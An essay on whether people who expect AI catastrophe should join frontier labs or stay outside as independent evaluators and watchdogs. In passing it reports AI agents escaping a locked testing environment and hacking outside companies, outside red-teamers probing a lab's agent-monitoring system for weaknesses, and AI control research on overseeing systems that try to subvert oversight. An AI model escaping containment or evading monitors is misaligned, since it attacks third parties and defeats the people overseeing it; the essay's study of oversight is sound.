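# Independence from frontier AI labs as a reason for pessimists to stay outside

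## The choice and the terms it depends on

Some people who think advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe decline to work at the frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models. At the end of 2026, the leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One reason for declining is independence. These people expect to judge the labs more soundly, and to speak about them more freely, if they owe the labs nothing.

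Suppose a machine-learning researcher must weigh independence in choosing between two job offers. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. A frontier lab offers her a job on its safety team, with a large salary and equity. A watchdog, an outside group that monitors the labs and reports publicly on their conduct, offers her much lower pay. At the lab, she would work with models the public has never seen and might get to argue with the people who decide when to release them. At the watchdog, she would work mostly from public documents but could publish whatever she concluded.

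Her 30 percent is her risk estimate. A pessimist, in this discussion, is someone with a high risk estimate who also doubts that the labs' present plans will lower it enough. The doubt matters because a researcher who put the risk at 30 percent but trusted a lab's plan to lower it to 2 percent would have an obvious reason to help carry out that plan. The word implies no criticism, and the pessimist may be right. A high estimate doesn't settle the choice by itself, since it raises the stakes of both jobs.

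The lab can offer her access and, perhaps, influence. Access is the ability to see what the public cannot, such as unreleased models, internal test results, deliberations and staff. Influence is the ability to change what a lab does, from within or from outside. Access doesn't necessarily bring influence. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, had some access to GPT-4 and Claude when it ran early pilot tests on them, but according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about deployment. Working from outside the labs, METR had also prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and by its own account many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea.

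The watchdog's main offer is credibility, or how far an audience believes a source, which can differ from how accurate the source is. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff are to imagine publishing a conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator could fail that test and still have every fact right. Audiences also distrust evaluators for different reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on AI safety. An evaluator can't answer that complaint by refusing a lab's money.

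### Five kinds of independence

Independence means having no ties to a lab that could affect what a person concludes or says. These ties include money, contracts, access, career hopes and friendships, and ending one does not end the others.

Financial independence is the sort that people check first. Salary and grants from a lab reduce it. Equity probably reduces it more, because the holder stands to lose wealth if her own findings delay a release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Outside groups differ in the financial ties they accept. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, though it uses a large supply of free tokens (metered use of the models) from the companies. Apollo Research's *Our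 Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its page *Support us* also lists large AI companies such as Google among its funders and contract partners. Despite such ties, a group like Epoch can do much of its work from public data, which labs can't withdraw.

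Money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which set up the organisations that evaluate those companies. He plainly doubts that putting a charity in between removes the connection between the investors and the evaluators.

Contractual independence concerns what a person has promised not to say. A confidentiality agreement covers particular facts, while a broader non-disparagement agreement bars criticism, even when it is based on public facts. METR's early pilots show that an organisation can have financial independence without contractual independence. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had accepted no payment from frontier labs for running evaluations, but the pilots took place under non-disclosure agreements that gave METR no right to share its findings outside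 the labs. Former employees can end up in a similar position. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which could leave them unable to criticise the company after they quit.

Independence of access depends on whether the lab can withdraw what a person needs in order to work. Someone who grades labs on their public documents has almost complete independence of this kind, but an evaluator who needs unreleased models does not, however good her contract. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. These terms give METR a good deal of contractual independence, but Anthropic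 still supplies the office space, hardware and logins. Experts cited in the same report also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

Career independence means not hoping for a later job at a lab. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes a pre-IPO assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The assessment followed a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The checklist's question covers only whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the lab or a direct competitor, and the recorded answer was "No". An evaluator could therefore give that answer truthfully and still have a large personal interest in staying on good terms with the lab. Academic journals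 usually require more disclosure; the policy of *PNAS*, a general science journal, covers the previous 48 months. This tie is hard to remove altogether, because labs hire for the same skills that make someone able to check their safety claims. Barnes says METR has to compete directly with the labs to recruit people who might otherwise work there.

Social independence is the hardest to write into a policy. Bak-Coleman invents a case to make the point. A brother and sister found an AI company; the brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. He now has no equity and no salary from it, but his sister is still there. The real ties are mostly milder and more ordinary. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on reading the written reasoning of AI models, with co-authors who included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind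 and Meta. Both men later joined OpenAI. Nobody needs to suspect anyone of bad faith to see that people find it harder to be harsh about their co-authors. (Friends pull in other directions too. A watchdog employee whose whole circle expects catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a lab has done something well. Independence from the labs gives no protection against that.)

If the researcher takes the lab's offer, she gives up most of these at once. Balesni and Korbak's later history shows how much can then depend on the employer. By 2026 they had both access and a route to influence. Balesni, for example, discussed a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive. That autumn OpenAI fired the pair and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and they lost their access. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times carried as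 *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this and say that they never shared confidential material with anyone outside.

She would start at the watchdog with no lab salary and no obligation to any lab to stay silent. Her career and social independence from labs would depend on her plans and the people she knows.

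### The work available outside

Three kinds of outside work need no lab's permission. A watchdog can publish a scorecard that grades the labs on stated safety criteria, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, does in its AI Safety Index. It can comment on the safety frameworks that the leading labs each publish, which set out the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Commentators look for vague thresholds and missing commitments, and they compare the labs' promises, as METR did for twelve companies in a study that Longterm Wiki summarises under *METR's analysis of 12 companies*. A watchdog can also support whistleblowers, the present or former insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public. Whistleblowers may need a lawyer, advice on which disclosures the law protects, and sometimes money to live on.

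Third-party evaluation, by contrast, usually needs the lab's cooperation, because most of the work of testing a lab's models or reviewing its safety claims from outside requires information that only the lab can provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Updates* page records that in the autumn one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They could not have done this using only public documents. A newer version of the role is the embedded evaluator, who has continuing access inside a lab but is employed by another organisation. In return for access, evaluators accept limits on what they may repeat. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)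 describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover even its relationships with labs.

Events in 2026 led governments and the labs themselves to ask for outside scrutiny. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR's report on the incident alarmed people well beyond the field. OpenAI paused some of its training over the following months. In September more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks every frontier company to admit evaluators that it neither owns nor governs and whose pay does not depend on what they find. By October, as Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits of AI.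 In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the same week.

The word "independent" was used often in all this, and the five kinds of independence help in interpreting it. Mother Jones noted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that under OpenAI's agreements, the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Those limits would apply even to an assessor who owned no OpenAI stock.

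### The independence argument and the participation objection

A pessimist may turn down a lab job for either of two reasons. The independence argument is that they can judge and speak better from outside, while the participation objection is that working there does harm. Rogero's essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* contains both. On participation, he argues that until someone has a dependable way to align AI (make it do what people intend), research that advances frontier capabilities brings extinction closer. He extends this to most of the labs' safety work, which in his view "enables or excuses continued scaling" and doesn't address the hard problems. His point about independence comes later, under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated", where he argues that institutional pressure inside a lab distorts employees' thinking.

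The independence argument and the participation objection are separate, because a change in the job can weaken one without weakening the other. If the lab paid in cash with no equity, guaranteed the researcher's post for ten years and let her publish anything she liked, much of the independence argument would no longer apply, though she would still have colleagues to avoid upsetting. The participation objection would be just as strong, because her work would help the lab as much as before. If the lab instead stopped training frontier models and only tested other companies' systems, the participation objection would lose most of its force. The independence argument would still apply if she wanted to judge that lab's conduct, because her salary and her friends would still come from the lab.

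Wanting to stay independent and fearing doing harm are separate reasons to stay outside, and many people could reasonably hold one and reject the other. A researcher might believe that a lab's safety team does more good than harm, but stay out because she knows she tends to adopt her colleagues' views. Another might trust her own judgment inside a lab and have no wish to be a public critic, but refuse the job because she thinks the whole enterprise is too dangerous to assist. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists both the risk of doing harm and the effect of financial and social incentives on clear thinking as drawbacks, but still treats a lab job as an important option for people who want to reduce the risk from AI.

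Staying outside a lab is supposed to protect both a pessimist's judgment and her freedom to speak, but different ties to the lab threaten each. A non-disparagement agreement can stop her from voicing her views without changing them, while equity and friendships can bias her judgment even if she is legally free to say anything. A lab that relaxed its contracts would therefore address the concern about speech but do little about the one about judgment.

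The two arguments also lead to different jobs. Someone persuaded only by the independence argument could work for a third-party evaluator with a clear conscience if its ties to the lab were weak enough. Someone who accepts the participation objection in Rogero's strong form would still have to ask whether a favourable report from an outside evaluator would also help to excuse continued scaling.

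## The case for staying outside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting frontier development, published Rogero's essay *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* in June 2025. Rogero rules out working for organisations explicitly trying to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to join one. He still suggests that people with machine-learning skills consider METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, all of which work with the labs at times.

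### Why Rogero says no

Rogero argues that no lab has outlined a workable way to align a system smarter than people, and that all of them spend far more on making models capable than on making them safe. Nobody knows in advance how capable a model must be before a mistake becomes irreversible. He therefore declines to say whose plan is best and asks instead which lab could notice that its efforts were failing and stop scaling until it understood more. He thinks no major lab could.

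Applicants often tell him they would work only on safety. He replies that the lab will use whatever they find. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly as an alignment technique, and it made chatbots marketable. Even tests for dangerous capabilities can give engineers a score to raise. A safety researcher who found something important might also have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

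Rogero also doesn't think she could steer the lab. She would have to win a senior position without losing her own views, push the organisation against its economic incentives and then survive the backlash. He thinks people have already tried this at OpenAI and lost. His evidence is that many safety-focused staff left. This is suggestive but hard to interpret, because he says some left to avoid bias or do better work elsewhere, and others because they lacked support. He doesn't name a decision that insiders fought and lost.

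Commenters on Rogero's essay pressed him hardest on whether labs would adopt outsiders' work. One asked how anyone would align the leading labs' systems if those labs employed no alignment researchers, since somebody inside has to build outsiders' work into the product. Rogero answered that he was advising the next applicant, not proposing that all alignment researchers leave the labs. He added that if outsiders wrote a flawless manual for alignment, a company's ordinary engineers could probably follow it. He also argued that if Anthropic's alignment staff advised against training the next model, the company couldn't follow that advice for long, because investors would leave.

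The point about the next applicant is a good one, because a lab may need some people who can use outside research without needing one more. The point about the manual is weaker, because nobody has such a manual. Outsiders today mostly produce partial results, which take skill and access to a lab's own models to apply.

Another commenter challenged the starting judgment, arguing that if the labs have even a 20 percent chance of building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), someone who raised it to 20.01 percent would have done something extraordinary. A defender of Rogero replied by supposing that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem. An insider who added 0.01 percentage points to the lab's chance would then do net harm if her work also sped up the lab and lowered the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025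 points.

The defender didn't show the working, but the figure is correct if the two efforts succeed or fail independently. The lab's gain matters only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002, to the overall probability of success. The nonprofits' loss matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the lab fails, so it subtracts 0.8 × 0.0025, which is also 0.002. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a lab that fails at alignment causes the catastrophe before the nonprofits finish. Even if they finish, a lab still has to use their solution. Including these possibilities would reduce the value of the nonprofits' 80 percent chance of success and make the insider's contribution look better.

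Much of this case depends on Rogero's claim that no lab is on track, and people who take extinction seriously disagree about that claim more than they did. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes researchers who now think most of the work is done. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Rogero's essay had recommended Dalrymple's work to readers who wanted to do something useful outside the labs. Dalrymple's revision doesn't show that any lab is on track, and the article's title rejects the idea that alignment is solved, but worried readers can no longer be expected to take Rogero's claim for granted.

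### The independence argument in five steps

Most of what Rogero says against the labs belongs to the participation objection. The independence argument has to be assembled from several writers, who each supply parts of it:

1. Someone has to judge the labs' claims about safety.
2. Working for a lab biases a person's judgment or restricts what she can say.
3. Audiences discount judges who have a stake in the verdict.
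4. The changes a pessimist thinks necessary must come from outside the labs.
5. So a pessimist does more good outside.

Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who left OpenAI in October 2024, gives the clearest argument for premise 1. As Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that companies' private interests diverge from society's, and that safety commitments are hard to make credible and hard to verify. Both problems encourage companies to cut corners. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that a lab needs the public to see its systems as safe, and that this is easier to achieve than making them safe. He concludes that safety teams mostly make a lab's systems seem safer, which makes outsiders less willing to restrict the company.

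Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who debated the point with him, thought this implied that labs should spend less on safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before believing it. He also doubted that investors or regulators can tell a good safety team from a poor one. If they can't, a better team would hardly change how safe the lab looks to them. Remmelt Ellen called that a fair argument. Premise 1 still holds, because outsiders who can't judge a safety team's quality need help from someone with that ability.

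In October 2023, Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to planning its finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, found that later versions lacked this commitment and that the published list of changes didn't mention its removal. He also reports that two early investors left talks with Anthropic's chief executive believing that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic did push it in 2024. Some employees remembered this restraint as a strategic priority at the time, never a commitment. Other commenters complained that Samin leaves too little room for leaders who honestly change their minds. He also protects many of his sources, so readers can't check everything he reports, but they can confirm the missing commitment by comparing two public documents.

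Premise 2 concerns both speech and judgment, and documents support the part about speech. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Simon Willison quotes, saw OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreement. It lasted for life and barred signers from admitting it existed, and departing employees who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity. Anthropic had used severance agreements with a similar non-disparagement clause that was also kept secret. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that he had been barred from mentioning the clause. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said that the company was removing such terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

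Current staff face milder limits. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage accepts that a company may reasonably review what its researchers publish, but says that for him "the constraints have become too much". Business Insider reported that he also described a common feeling at OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs".

The evidence about judgment is thinner. Brundage wrote that he wanted to be less biased, and that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He was speaking from experience, as was Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whose remark Rogero cites. Beyond that remark, Rogero only asserts that pressure distorts what employees think. Remmelt Ellen asserts that long hours among similarly paid colleagues impair people's judgment. His one example is a lab researcher who agreed to look at his long outline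 on AI control and never got back to him, which may only mean that the researcher was busy.

Premise 3 is supported by little more than assertion. Brundage says that people are right to ask questions when insiders speak. The others barely argue for the premise, and Cotton-Barratt gives an example against it. He thinks a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. Perhaps audiences discount insiders' reassurances but give extra weight to their warnings, because warnings go against their interests. If so, the premise is weakest for pessimists, the people it is meant to support, because they mostly want to warn. Experiments on conflicts of interest test this better than anecdotes.

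The argument depends most on premise 4, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, defends it most fully. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) concedes that joining once made sense. In 2016, when the labs were small and newcomers could still shape their culture, she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI. She thinks this stopped making sense after ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win, and OpenAI's safety teams proved expendable. She argues that one idealist won't influence a thousand colleagues who have duties to investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

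Elmore worries most about silence, which also affects people who never take a job at a lab. Some have signed agreements. Others hope a lab will hire them, want to cooperate with people who work there, or defer to friends who think well of the company. When a commenter called Jason asked what would happen if effective altruists left the labs all at once, Elmore said that almost nothing would change at the labs but that the movement outside would become clearer and stronger. Her argument therefore rests almost entirely on independence, since people whose departure would change almost nothing at a lab can't be doing much direct harm there.

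Elmore and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about whether outside pressure could achieve what she wants. Cotton-Barratt thought public agreement against building larger models was practically infeasible without some prior shift, such as a consensus among scientists or widespread alarm at AI's effects on daily life. Elmore pointed to nuclear nonproliferation treaties. He replied that AI is also enormously valuable commercially, which makes a pause harder than any past treaty. Rogero sides with Elmore, arguing that the most reckless company sets the pace and that many policymakers are privately worried. Brundage makes the much weaker claim that regulation "can help reduce" the gap between private and public interests.

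Samin's evidence supports both staying outside a lab and working inside one. Anthropic dropped its concealed agreements after Oliver Habryka, an outsider, disclosed them publicly. But Samin also describes Anthropic's lobbying over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers. By his account, Anthropic behaved better than other AI companies only because its staff pushed back. He offers this as criticism of the leadership, but it is also an example of insiders influencing a lab. His advice is correspondingly narrower than Rogero's or Elmore's. He urges people not to advance capabilities at Anthropic and has said he has no strong view about alignment work there.

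Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. The first three show that the world needs some judges who don't work for labs. Cotton-Barratt told Elmore that her argument showed only that some people should keep their distance, though she wanted everyone to. How much one more outsider adds depends on how many there already are and how good that person is at outside work. Premise 4 could supply what's missing, but only if the necessary changes can't start inside labs, and a high risk estimate doesn't obviously establish that.

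### How assimilation is supposed to work

Rogero warns the engineers that a lab will assimilate them, and Elmore says that people who join for influence have been "frogboiled", after the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heating water. Neither sets out the steps by which this happens, but most of them appear in their remarks and the comment threads. To illustrate them, we can suppose that the researcher with two job offers, who puts the risk at 30 percent, accepts the lab's.

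When a pessimist joins a lab, the information she gets changes first. Every day she watches capable people work on safeguards, and she hears the reasons behind decisions that looked careless from outside. Anthropic employees told one visitor that their chief executive gave compelling answers to probing questions in meetings. She hears the case against the lab less often, perhaps in an angry post that gets a detail wrong. Everything she learns may be true, but more of it now favors the lab.

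She also comes to respect her colleagues, and wants their respect in return. Calling the company reckless now means calling them reckless. An Anthropic shareholder commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* reported noticing pressure from a social circle, a secure and prestigious job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know.

Her equity biases her in the same direction. Elmore says that even a small private investment ties the investor's success to the lab's. The Anthropic shareholder thought equity contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction" of the bias. That may be right, but Jason suspected that people systematically underestimate how much money and prestige affect their beliefs.

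Then there is the cost of admitting a mistake. After two years she can't conclude that the lab does harm without concluding that she helped, and she has probably told sceptical friends that she was right to go. It is easier to decide that this release is acceptable and save her objection for the next one. One of Samin's supporters diagnosed something like it in the effective altruists who had trusted OpenAI and then Anthropic, and who, he thought, were now avoiding embarrassment. (It is a guess about motives, and an easy one to make about anybody who disagrees.)

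A new employee who becomes less worried may have learned something, or something besides evidence may have changed her mind, and it is hard for her to tell which. If she reasons well, her 30 percent estimate already averages over everything she might find out. She can expect the estimate to move, but not in a direction she knows in advance. If she predicts before her first day that two years at the lab will bring it down to about 12 percent, either she has grounds to lower it now or she expects something besides evidence to lower it.

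Samin applies a similar test to Anthropic's leaders. He argues that if they were only learning, their views would shift in both directions, but their views have moved steadily towards what a racing company needs. The test is much weaker when applied in hindsight, because evidence sometimes points the same way for years. Dalrymple's estimate fell a long way while he worked for a government agency.

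Pessimists can also be suspected of believing what suits them. One of Rogero's defenders said that researchers have a motive to believe ordinary machine learning will solve alignment, because the belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. His opponent had heard the same said of theorists, who get pleasant jobs at nonprofits by believing that ordinary methods will fail. Labs pay much more, so the two cases aren't equal, but a motive on one side doesn't show that the other side is right.

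### Safeguards for people who join anyway

Under Elmore's post, Jason asked how someone could resist these pressures. He suggested that she live well below her salary and save the rest, so that she never needs the job to keep up her standard of living. He also suggested that she have enough friends unconnected to the lab, and state publicly which events would make her reconsider and which would make her leave. Finally, he suggested a plan for checking, as objectively as possible, whether the job was changing her, and asked what such a check would look like, but nobody answered him. Samin similarly asks Anthropic's staff whether they can record in advance the evidence that would make them quit. 80,000 Hours' guidance on lab jobs includes advice on reducing the downsides.

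None of these writers offers evidence that the safeguards work. Jason posed his as questions and said he was open to the answer that no meaningful protection exists. Each safeguard could plausibly counter one part of the mechanism. Savings make it easier to resign but don't make her want her colleagues' respect any less, and outside friends help only if she still listens when they criticise her employer. Red lines look strongest, because she sets them before the pressure starts. But she also decides whether something has crossed them, whereas a company's published commitments have at least left old versions for a critic like Samin to compare. Testing the safeguards fairly would also be difficult, since people who take such precautions are probably harder to assimilate anyway.

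Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, even though he puts the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in the double digits. He acknowledges the risks to his judgment and his freedom to speak, and sets out safeguards and conditions under which he would leave. Outsiders can see whether he stays, but if a condition depends on something that happens inside the company, they may have to take his word for whether it has been met.

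## The case for working inside a lab despite a high risk estimate

Carlsmith accepts much of the case against the labs. He thinks that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that no private company should be able to put everyone at such risk, and that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to carry on. He joined the company anyway because he thinks frontier labs are unusually well placed to do some useful work and Anthropic is unusually likely to do it. It could study alignment on frontier models and share the results, or publish demonstrations of frightening behaviour. He also doubts that people who want to restrain AI development must work from outside, since a lab can support regulation and offer credible evidence of danger.

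Greg Colbourn, who wants an international treaty to restrain the labs, replied that the post read like a full justification for refusing the job. He thought Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat. Another commenter, Richard Chappell, answered that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. Whether Carlsmith weighed them well depends partly on how much he would have given up by staying outside the labs.

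### What staying outside gives up

If the researcher with two job offers goes to the watchdog, she will mostly study models after the lab has decided to release them, too late to affect that decision. At the lab, she could test them before that decision. She could also train deliberately flawed models to see whether safety methods catch the flaws, which is much easier with the lab's own models and tools.

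She would also learn how the lab works. Carlsmith had written about frontier AI from a distance for years, and he expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic even if he didn't stay. A commenter hoped he would help outsiders decide how far to trust the company. That may be optimistic, since some of the information that would settle the question is probably confidential.

An insider's findings also reach decision-makers more directly. Before an outsider's paper changes anything, someone at a lab has to read it, decide that it justifies a change and find the time to make one. Inside a lab, part of a manager's job is to get researchers' results to the people who decide. This matters most if dangerous systems are only a few years away, because outside research may not reach the labs in time.

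But outsiders can reach several labs at once. Suppose an insider's result has an even chance of changing practice at her own lab and is never shared outside it, while an outsider's published result has a one in eight chance of changing practice at each of four labs. On average, each result changes practice at half a lab, so the insider has no advantage. She would have one if she could also publish, which labs don't always allow. Labs do adopt ideas from outside. For example, Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, and the labs later took it up.

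80,000 Hours counts better infrastructure and stronger collaborators among a lab's advantages for safety research. More compute lets a researcher run many small experiments as well as a few large ones, and quick answers from expert colleagues save her time. How much she benefits depends on what she studies, since testing methods for supervising large models can use far more compute than theoretical work. But she would probably spend her time on the lab's existing research programme, while an outsider has more freedom to start something the labs have neglected. A pessimist who agrees with Rogero that the labs' methods don't address the hard problems would gain little from pursuing those methods faster.

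The boldest claim for lab jobs is that employees might influence a few decisions that matter more than years of research. Caleb Parikh, replying to Elmore, began his list of reasons to join with "productively steering an AI lab during crunch time". He also mentioned influencing colleagues' views and how the lab deploys its systems.

Holden Karnofsky's account of how he would decide whether to pause shows why working inside a lab could matter. In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, he said, speaking only for himself, that no capability threshold would settle the question. The hard case is a model that might be able to take over the world and might want to, when nobody can tell. He would then ask what a pause could achieve, since governments and other labs might be alarmed enough to act or might dismiss it and carry on. He would consult his policy team and people with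 contacts at other companies. If labs do decide this way, an outsider can't settle the question by publishing a better test, and the few people whom the leaders consult could have a great deal of influence.

A new safety researcher is unlikely to be one of them. Carlsmith is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing even if that would cripple its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if it should. One commenter asked whether investors would replace a chief executive who tried to drop out. The commenter understood that, as of November 2024, a separate trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats, but that a supermajority of shareholders could perhaps change the trust's structure first.

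An employee's equity might even help her persuade colleagues. A commenter on Carlsmith's post imagined an employee admitting that caution would cost her money too, and asking her colleagues to do the right thing anyway. An outsider can't make that appeal. The same commenter thought that equity doesn't help persuade the public, many of whom assume that a lab's warnings about extinction are good for business.

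Parikh also mentioned whistleblowing. If a model starts to behave dangerously inside a lab, employees are the people most likely to see it, and governments may hear of it only if some of those employees are worried enough to tell them. Whistleblowing is most useful if employees notice the danger in time, and having worried employees doesn't guarantee that. OpenAI employed many people who worried about such things when its agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents had first escaped a locked testing environment, and they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

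Parikh's list also includes donations. An Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter. A pessimist could fund a good deal of outside work this way, though METR wouldn't accept her money.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, which based its review on three surveys of people it regards as experts, favours only some lab jobs. These are technical safety research, some governance work, designing the rules for safe release, and information security, which includes preventing model theft. It thinks someone in these roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. It advises readers to avoid nearly all other roles, from capabilities research to sales, unless they trust the company's leadership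 enough to feel "awesome" about it.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about influencing labs from the inside. In May 2024, its *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the possibility of shaping a lab's governance, security and standards among the advantages of joining. The current review, which the charity last revised substantially in August 2024, omits this advantage and advises that a wish to influence a lab's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. An employee can still object or even resign, but 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases this won't make a difference. Its case for joining therefore depends mainly on the work a new employee would do there.

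80,000 Hours discloses its own tie to the labs. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (the newer name of Carlsmith's former employer). He is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer appeal to lab staff, is more hopeful. It says they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". That could happen if labs automate research, because employees have less bargaining power once a lab can do without them. The charity reports that current OpenAI employees objected to the company's political activities and won "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but it doesn't describe these. Its other examples from OpenAI are people who left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential forecast. Their careers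 suggest that a lab job can prepare someone for important work elsewhere, which is a different benefit from changing the lab.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the hack, employees of the frontier labs published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that the labs believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

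SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the 1,134 people who had signed the letter at launch. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Carlsmith signed, as did Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired that autumn. A rough count that evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

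The letter shows that worried lab employees can state their fears in public, at least when their leaders broadly agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, which is close to what Rogero says from outside. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, and a watchdog can't speak from their positions. The list of signatories would have been shorter if every pessimist had taken Rogero's advice. One of thezvi's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals like this letter give them cover to act.

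It is much less clear whether the staff changed what either company wanted. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Anthropic said that its own research, published the month before, had pointed to the same need. The Hugging Face breach had shaken Altman and led OpenAI to pause training, and Axios reported that he told a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. Both companies could easily have taken the same position without the letter. Endorsing it also required little of either company, because the signatories were asking the government for help and a lab could agree without delaying any model. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, and it made no further concession by signing.

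Another 267 of the launch-day signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have had private reasons, but that is a lot of caution about a letter that some of the industry's most senior people signed openly.

The signatories also accepted vague wording to get more people to sign. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter as progress but thought it understated the danger. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi also preferred Soares's version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Soares could use the word because he didn't need signatures from lab executives.

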